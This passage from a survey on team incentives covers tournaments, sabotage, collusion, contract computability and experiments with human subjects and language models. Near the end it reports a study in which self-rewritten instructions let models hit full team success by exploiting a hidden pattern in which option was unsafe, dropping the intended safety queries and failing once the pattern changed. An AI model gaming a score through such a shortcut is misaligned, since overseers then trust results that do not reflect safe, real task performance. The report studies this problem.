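The practical case for tournaments is that agents' ranks may be easier to observe than their individual output. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why firms pay salespeople by output but let executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills have not changed, and the raise can make sense as a prize that motivated all the candidates. Fleckinger and colleagues add that a principal who judges performance subjectively cannot save money by understating it, because she has to pay the prize to someone.

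Contests between unequal agents are less efficient than contests between equals. Lazear and Rosen show that if some workers have lower costs of effort and employers can't tell which, everyone prefers to enter the contest meant for the stronger workers. In the resulting mixed contests, one type generally works too much and the other too little. Employers therefore need to sort contestants by credentials or past performance, or use handicaps if they can see the differences.

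### Sabotage and help

An agent whose pay falls when his colleague does well has a reason to make the colleague do badly. In the example with the shared shock, suppose each agent can also raise or lower his colleague's result by *h*, at a cost of *kh*²/2. Under the best comparison, his pay falls by 0.273 for each unit his colleague produces. If *k* is 1, so that changing a colleague's result costs the same as improving his own, he lowers it by 0.273. The contract that yielded 0.182 per agent then makes a net loss of 0.128 per agent.

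Itoh's model shows how the principal should adapt. The next table applies it to the example, in which the correlation between results is 0.75.

| Cost of affecting the colleague's result | Weight on own result | Weight on colleague's result | Surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to do so | 0.364 | −0.273 | 0.182 |
| k = 3 | 0.263 | −0.105 | 0.114 |
| k = 5/3 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 |
| k = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

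When sabotage is possible but hard, the principal still ties each agent's pay to how he compares with the other, but less strongly, and tolerates a little sabotage. Lazear (1989) similarly found that a smaller gap between the winner's and loser's pay may be better. When agents can easily influence each other's results, the principal does better to reward each agent for his colleague's result too, so that they help each other. Her worst case is in between, where the benefits of comparing agents and of encouraging help cancel out, and she pays each agent only for his own result.

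Itoh finds that, in general, the principal should reward help if the correlation is below a threshold and compare the agents if it is above. In the example the threshold is 1.25/*k*, so if *k* is below 1.25, she should reward help at any correlation. She may also be able to separate the agents, for instance by placing two candidates for promotion in California and Massachusetts. With *k* = 1, separating and comparing them is better than rewarding help if the correlation exceeds about 0.58.

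A stake in a colleague's task exposes the agent to more risk and lets the colleague do less. The principal can still gain from offering it, because the first bit of help is almost no burden to the agent in this model, and because the principal can pay the colleague less for the lower effort. If helping instead takes attention from the agent's own task, a small stake produces no help and only adds risk. That may be why Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, finds that the principal wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork.

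Comparison can distort other decisions too. Holmström warns that it would generally be unwise to remove the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because they should take those prices into account when they invest.

### Agreements between the agents

Relative pay also gives agents a reason to agree on low effort. In the example with successes and failures, suppose the link is positive and an agent who succeeds alone gets a bonus of 0.5. If both work, each nets 0.03. If both are idle, each nets 0.075, because the chance that exactly one succeeds hardly changes and neither bears the cost of effort. Each would gain by secretly working while the other is idle, so the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the contract induces effort only if they fail to cooperate. A bonus for joint success gives them no such reason to collude, although it may allow a second equilibrium in which both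 are idle.

Agreements between agents can benefit the principal if the agents see each other's effort and keep their promises. Suppose the two results in the linear example are independent, each with variance 4, and neither agent can affect the other's result. Paying each agent only on his own result yields a surplus of 0.10 per agent. If the principal instead gives each agent a sixth of each result, the two together hold a third of each, and they agree on the effort that is best for the pair. Each then works as hard as if he held a third of his own result, but they share the risk, and the surplus per agent rises to 0.167.

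With a correlation of 0.75, the same approach yields at most 0.111, less than the 0.182 from comparing agents who make no agreements. The two methods are equally good at a correlation of 0.5. Itoh's analysis assumes that agents always keep their promises, an assumption he concedes is extreme. If agents cannot see each other's effort, agreements between them never benefit the principal.

### Many actions and a joint reward

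The principal's reward may depend on all the agents' results together, even when she observes each one. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies this case with risk-neutral agents and limited liability. Each agent can have any finite number of actions, and his action alone determines the probabilities of his outcome. The agents' outcomes are independent given their actions.

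By the informativeness rule, the principal loses nothing by paying each agent for his own outcome only. Let Pᵢ(aᵢ) be the lowest expected pay that makes agent *i* choose action aᵢ. One small linear program finds it, and no other agent's action appears in that program. The principal then chooses the profile a that maximizes

R(a) − Σ Pᵢ(aᵢ),

where R(a) is the expected reward. With twenty agents and three actions each, 60 programs give every price. But there are still about 3.5 billion profiles to compare, because the value of one agent's work depends on what the others do.

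The earlier example from Babaioff and colleagues shows the value of observing each agent's result. Each of two agents succeeds at his task with probability 3/4 if he works, at a cost of 1, and 1/4 if he doesn't. If the principal sees each task's result, she pays an agent 2 when he succeeds, whatever his colleague does, so an agent who works receives 1.5 on average. The table gives the project value above which she hires.

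| Decision | She sees only the project's result | She sees each task's result | She sees effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire both agents, if both tasks must succeed | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hire the first agent, if one success is enough | 5.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Hire the second agent, if one success is enough | 103 | 12 | 8 |

When both tasks must succeed, the principal gains nothing by observing each task's result separately. If the colleague works, an agent's work triples the project's chance of success, just as it triples his own task's. When one success is enough, his work raises the project's chance of success only from 13/16 to 15/16, so the joint result is weak evidence of his effort and pay based on it is expensive.

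### What can be computed

Castiglioni and colleagues divide rewards into those with increasing returns, where improving some outcomes adds more to the reward when outcomes are already high, and those with diminishing returns, where it adds less.

With increasing returns, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best profit is NP-hard in general. This holds even if the principal pays nothing and only has to choose each agent's action from several that the agent finds equally attractive. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore include recommended actions in the contract, rather than assume that indifferent agents will find the combination that is best for the principal.

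Under increasing returns, the exact optimum becomes easy to compute if costlier actions always make higher outcomes more likely. Any two action profiles can be rearranged into two new ones, one with each agent's costlier action and one with each agent's less costly action. Total pay across the two profiles stays the same, because each agent still takes the same two actions. The total reward cannot fall, because high outcomes are worth more when they occur together. The principal's profit is therefore supermodular in the agents' effort levels, and known algorithms maximize such functions in polynomial time, whereas with a shared outcome, complements ruled out any constant-factor approximation.

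The problem is harder when rewards have diminishing returns. With *n* agents, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a 1/n^(1−δ) fraction of the best profit, for any constant δ above zero. When the principal sees only a joint result, she can secure a constant fraction with submodular rewards, because dismissing some agents makes the others cheaper to motivate and so leaves her a comfortable profit. When she observes individual outcomes, dismissing some agents doesn't change the payments needed to motivate the others, so the best profit can be a small difference between a large reward and large total payments.

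Castiglioni and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with a different guarantee. If the best contract has expected reward R and expected pay P, their algorithm earns with high probability at least

(1 − 1/e)R − P,

up to a small error, where e is the base of natural logarithms and 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. If R is 1 and P is 0.2, this secures 0.43 of a possible 0.8. If P is 0.5, it secures only 0.13 of a possible 0.5, and beyond 0.63 it secures nothing.

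Nearly the same guarantees hold when each agent privately knows his costs and his chances of success. The principal then draws each contract from a lottery that depends on the types the agents report, and each agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. As with secret recommendations, a best scheme may not exist, but the algorithm finds one that comes close to the limit of what schemes can achieve.

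When each agent has a separate outcome and these outcomes are independent, no agent's pay or prospects depend on what his colleagues do. This removes free-riding and the problem of multiple equilibria. If a common shock affects the outcomes, the principal gains by linking the agents' pay, and the agents are again playing a game in which each one's pay depends on the others' actions.

A principal who could observe each agent's output may prefer to see only the total. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* studies promises that no court enforces and that the parties keep only to preserve their relationship. If the principal sees individual outputs, the best scheme is a tournament whose winner must also pass a threshold. If she sees only the total, the best scheme is a bonus for the whole team when the total is high enough. The team scheme can be better than the tournament, and its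 efficiency may rise considerably with team size when outputs are negatively correlated.

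## Experiments with people and with language models

Economists can rarely test these models inside firms, because they can't observe a worker's cost of effort or how much the effort adds to output. In a laboratory they can set both, so the theory makes an exact prediction. Subjects choose numbers that stand for effort, and the experimenter deducts the cost from their earnings.

### Sharing the revenue

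Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several pay schemes on 408 students at New York University, most of them in groups of six. Each subject chose an effort e between 0 and 100 at a cost of e²/100. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit of output earned the group 1.5 points. The efficient effort was therefore 75, where the marginal cost, e/50, equals 1.5.

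In the baseline scheme, the six subjects split the revenue equally, as partners with a balanced budget might. Each subject received 0.25 points of every 1.5 he added to the revenue, so an effort of 12.5 maximized his own payoff whatever the others did. The same six played 25 rounds, and after each round they saw the group's output but not one another's efforts.

Mean effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last. Subjects started about a third of the way from the selfish prediction to the efficient effort and ended a tenth of the way. A subject who chose 18.6 instead of the selfish 12.5 gave up less than 0.4 points a round, compared with earnings of about 17 if everyone chose 12.5. With so little at stake, we can't tell from the last rounds whether subjects still wanted to help or were just imprecise.

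### Group targets and competing teams

Nalbantian and Schotter also tried two schemes meant to make an effort of 75 an equilibrium. The first was a group target, a version of Holmstrom's group penalty. The six group members shared the revenue if output reached 450, and otherwise each received about 1.1 points.

The efficient equilibrium is risky under this scheme. If everyone chooses 75, the group reaches the target only about half the time, because the random number is as likely to be negative as positive. The effort costs each subject 56.25 points whether or not the group succeeds, and he expects to net about 3.5 points. If one member cuts his effort to 30, the group cannot reach the target, and each of the others loses about 55 points. Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since nobody can reach 450 alone. It gives each subject a safe 1.1 points. So a subject who is sure that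 his colleagues will all choose 75 expects to gain only about 2.4 points by joining them rather than doing nothing, and he could lose more than twenty times as much if he is wrong.

Groups that missed the target often enough gave up, and their output collapsed. Bad luck was only part of the problem, because groups with targets still did worse than groups under the second scheme when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target to 240 or removed the random number. This suggests that doubts about colleagues mattered too.

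The second scheme was a tournament between two teams of six. Each team shared its own revenue, and the losing team paid the winners 360 points, or 60 per person. In the last five rounds, these teams produced more on average than groups with targets, and their results varied less from team to team. They averaged less than 300 units, although the theory predicted 450. Nalbantian and Schotter add that competition can undermine cooperation between teams that depend on each other.

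Groups that had first shared revenue worked less under a later target or tournament than groups that started under one of those schemes. Past play doesn't change which efforts are equilibria, but it can change what subjects expect of one another, and under a group target those expectations determine whether high effort is worthwhile. Under revenue sharing, a subject's best effort doesn't depend on what he expects of the others, and Nalbantian and Schotter found no significant effect of the group's history in that case.

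For comparison, some subjects received individual pay and faced random checks on their effort. The wage was 112.5 points but fell to 18.75 if a check found an effort below 75. With a 70% chance of a check, a subject who made no effort would lose about 66 points in expectation, more than the 56 saved by not working. With a 30% chance, the expected loss was only 28. The median subject chose the efficient effort when the chance was 70%. When it was 30%, median effort was close to zero among subjects who had already experienced the 70% checks, and at times higher among those who had not. Only 30 subjects took part in these sessions.

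The subjects could not talk or watch each other work. Nalbantian and Schotter point out that real colleagues can often do both, and so can agree on norms and enforce them. Most of the field studies they review find that group pay raises productivity, although many do not rule out other causes. Free-riding may therefore be more common in laboratory experiments than in real workplaces.

### Unequal pay for identical workers

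As the group target shows, a team may fail to reach a good equilibrium when a bad one also exists. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested whether unequal pay solves this problem, as Winter's theory predicts when the agents' efforts are complements. Three subjects each decided whether to work at a cost of 90, and their output depended on how many of them worked.

| Number who work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
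|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with complements | 20 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| Output with substitutes | 20 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose each subject receives 4 per unit and the efforts are complements. A subject who works alone adds 20 units, which earn him 80, less than his effort costs him. If the other two also work, he adds 35 units and earns 140, which is more than his cost. Everyone working and nobody working are therefore both equilibria.

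Suppose the three instead receive 5, 4 and 3 per unit, with the same total. The best-paid subject earns at least 5 × 20 = 100 from his own work, so he works whatever the others do. The second then earns at least 4 × 25 = 100 from working. Once both work, the third earns 3 × 35 = 105 from working, so the only equilibrium is for all three to work. With substitutes, the same pay should lead only the two better-paid subjects to work, because the third would add at most 25 units once the best-paid subject works, which would earn him only 75.

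Unequal pay raised effort when efforts were complements. Nearly everyone worked, including most of the lowest-paid subjects, even though Goerg and colleagues had assigned the pay rates at random. Significantly fewer subjects worked when efforts were complements but pay was equal. Subjects also worked significantly less when pay was unequal but efforts were substitutes, as predicted.

Equal pay did worse even though it required little trust. A subject would have gained by working even if they thought each colleague had only a 23% chance of working, independently of the other. Coordination can therefore fail even when a fairly pessimistic agent should be willing to work.

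The subjects' choices depended strongly on their own pay and hardly at all on their colleagues' pay, so resentment of unequal pay was not a serious obstacle. But in the theory, the lowest-paid agent works because he knows that the others are paid enough to work. If subjects largely ignored their colleagues' pay, it is unclear how many of them reasoned this way.

The experiment was small, with 35 groups that each played six rounds. The 2009 paper also has no treatment with equal pay and substitutes, so it can't show whether unequal pay does any harm when efforts are substitutes. In theory it shouldn't, because two of the three subjects would work under either scheme.

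### Higher pay and less effort

An agent may work partly because his effort leads a colleague to work too. If higher pay makes the colleague work regardless, the first agent loses this reason and may stop. In *Incentive reversal* (2009), Winter showed that this can happen whenever there is some complementarity between efforts, even if every agent is rational and cares only about money.

Klor and colleagues (2014), in *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, designed games to test the idea. Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games*, reprint the numbers from these games. In one game, two workers produce an output of 50 if neither makes an effort, 70 if one does and 100 if both do. Effort costs each worker 1,000, and the second worker sees what the first has done before deciding.

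At first the pay is 28 per unit for the first worker and 43 for the second. The second worker's effort earns him 43 × 30 = 1,290 if the first has worked but only 43 × 20 = 860 if he hasn't, so the second works only if the first does. The first worker therefore gets 28 × 100 − 1,000 = 1,800 if he works and 28 × 50 = 1,400 if he shirks, so he works.

Now the pay per unit rises to 31 for the first worker and 60 for the second. The second worker's effort earns him at least 60 × 20 = 1,200, more than its cost of 1,000, so he works whatever the first does. The first can get 31 × 100 − 1,000 = 2,100 by working or 31 × 70 = 2,170 by shirking, so he shirks. Output falls from 100 to 70. Even the second worker ends up slightly worse off, with 3,200 instead of 3,300, although his pay per unit has risen by 40%.

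The effect requires the second worker to see the first one's choice. If they choose at the same time, the theory predicts that neither works at the lower pay and only the second works at the higher pay, so the raise increases effort.

Klor and colleagues report that two experiments supported their prediction. According to Jalali and colleagues, higher pay reduced team performance in Klor's sequential games but not in the simultaneous ones. Jalali and colleagues then repeated the games with 182 students in Iran, with more mixed results. When the second worker could see the first one's choice, 54% of first workers made an effort at the lower pay and fewer than half did at the higher pay. The number of pairs in which both worked fell from 95 to 81 out of 273, but the number in which nobody worked also fell, from 68 to 35, so average output barely changed. The clearest loss was to the principal,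 who paid 28% more for nearly the same output.

The second workers responded less sharply to the first worker's choice than the theory requires. At the lower pay, 63% of them worked after the first had worked, and 45% worked after he had shirked. If these rates applied to the game described above, the first worker could expect about 1,490 from working and 1,650 from shirking. His influence on his colleague would then be too weak to make working worthwhile.

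First workers also made less effort at the higher pay when both workers chose at the same time. The theory doesn't explain this, because in those games effort always costs the first worker more than it earns him, so he should shirk at either level of pay. Yet 41% of first workers worked even at the higher pay. The subjects received no feedback between rounds, so they had less chance than Nalbantian and Schotter's groups to learn that shirking paid better.

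### Language models that can help a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's team problem into a text game for language models. Each of two agents must eventually pick from a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by making a query. Each agent must either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or forgo that reward and make the query, which costs a further *k*. After a query, the agent can post a warning for its teammate. The team succeeds if both agents pick the best safe option.

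To isolate the incentive, Malenfant first replaced the teammate with a script. The team then succeeds if the tested model queries and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the model receives a share α of it. A query thus gains the model α and costs it 0.35 + *k*, so a model that maximizes its own payoff should query only if

α > 0.35 + *k*.

If the query costs 0.10, for example, the boundary is a share of 0.45. Below that share, a query still benefits the team but reduces the model's own payoff.

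Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models at nine query costs. Three of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, switched close to the boundary. The table gives the average distance between the boundary and the share at which each model began to query more than half the time. It also shows how often each model queried when its share was just below, at and just above the boundary.

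| Model | Mean error | Queries at 0.05 below | Queries at the boundary | Queries at 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, although it always identified the better-paid action correctly when asked. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss and put its teammate's safety first. Muse Spark 1.1, the fifth model, also queried more than half the time in every condition, but it queried more often when its share was larger.

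Even Opus queried in 46.3% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff. Since it rarely queried just below the boundary, it must have queried more often where the loss was larger, which self-interest can't explain. The small mean error therefore describes where Opus switched, but is a poor guide to how it behaved further from the boundary.

When Malenfant let the models play the whole game without scripts, Fable 5 was far less helpful. It queried 56% of the time when queries were free, 6% when they cost 0.15 and never when they cost 0.40. The team never succeeded. How much a model helps in one setting may thus be a poor predictor of how much it helps in another.

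Sol changed in the opposite direction. In the full game, each agent receives half the value of success, so by the formula above, a selfish agent with a reliable teammate should stop querying once the cost exceeds 0.15. The two agents together gain from querying until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. It therefore behaved more like an agent that maximizes the team's score than one that maximizes its own.

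Some weaker models failed for reasons that have little to do with incentives. Gemma-2-2B made queries 78% of the time but passed on the information correctly in only 9% of cases. Low team success is therefore evidence of free-riding only if we know the agents could do the task.

### A shortcut that replaced the help

Malenfant also used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past games and rewrites its instructions to raise its score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3% because the agents no longer needed to help each other.

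In the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Nobody told the models this, but the rewritten instructions reflected it by telling each agent to take the second-best option. Team success under these instructions fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. Muse with its original instructions succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in these two versions, respectively, mostly by making queries.

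Opus reached 100% team success in the original game with three different sets of rewritten instructions, so this measure could not be used to distinguish them. One set relied on queries and still succeeded every time in the changed games. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed just as Muse's had.

The shortcut resembles the unknown actions in the work on robust contracts, because the score rewarded the result and the agents found a free way to produce it. Unlike those actions, this shortcut did no damage until the environment changed. Malenfant addressed this by training on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. A query earns credit only if it raises the score by more than it costs. With this method, Muse and Opus resumed querying and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

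### How far the evidence reaches

Agents followed their marginal incentives most closely when their best choice did not depend on what their colleagues did, as under repeated revenue sharing, under frequent checks and, for three of the language models, with a scripted teammate. Under group targets and equal pay for complements, agents had to trust one another, and many worked less than in the equilibrium the principal would choose. A designer will therefore underestimate effort in some teams by assuming that agents are selfish, and overestimate it in others by assuming that they will coordinate on the best equilibrium.

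People and models also worked when it was not in their own interest. Among Nalbantian and Schotter's subjects, most of this extra effort disappeared with practice. Jalali and colleagues' subjects and the models in the scripted test had no feedback to learn from, so it is unknown whether their extra effort would have lasted.

The experiments show that groups can end up in a bad equilibrium, but they give little guidance on how much a principal should pay to avoid it. None raised equal shares step by step to find the point at which agents trust each other enough to work. The human subjects also could not talk before choosing, although the argument for expecting the best equilibrium depends largely on communication. Malenfant's scripts removed the problem of equilibrium selection.

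The theory of agents with many actions is also largely untested. The human subjects either chose whether to work or picked a number on a single scale, so none faced several tasks where a colleague's choice changes which task is worth doing. Nobody tested secret recommendations or payments that depend on a private draw. The random checks come closest, but the subjects knew the odds and did not have to trust a mediator.

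In all of these experiments, the researchers set the pay. The results therefore concern how agents respond to a contract, and leave open whether a principal would design a good one.
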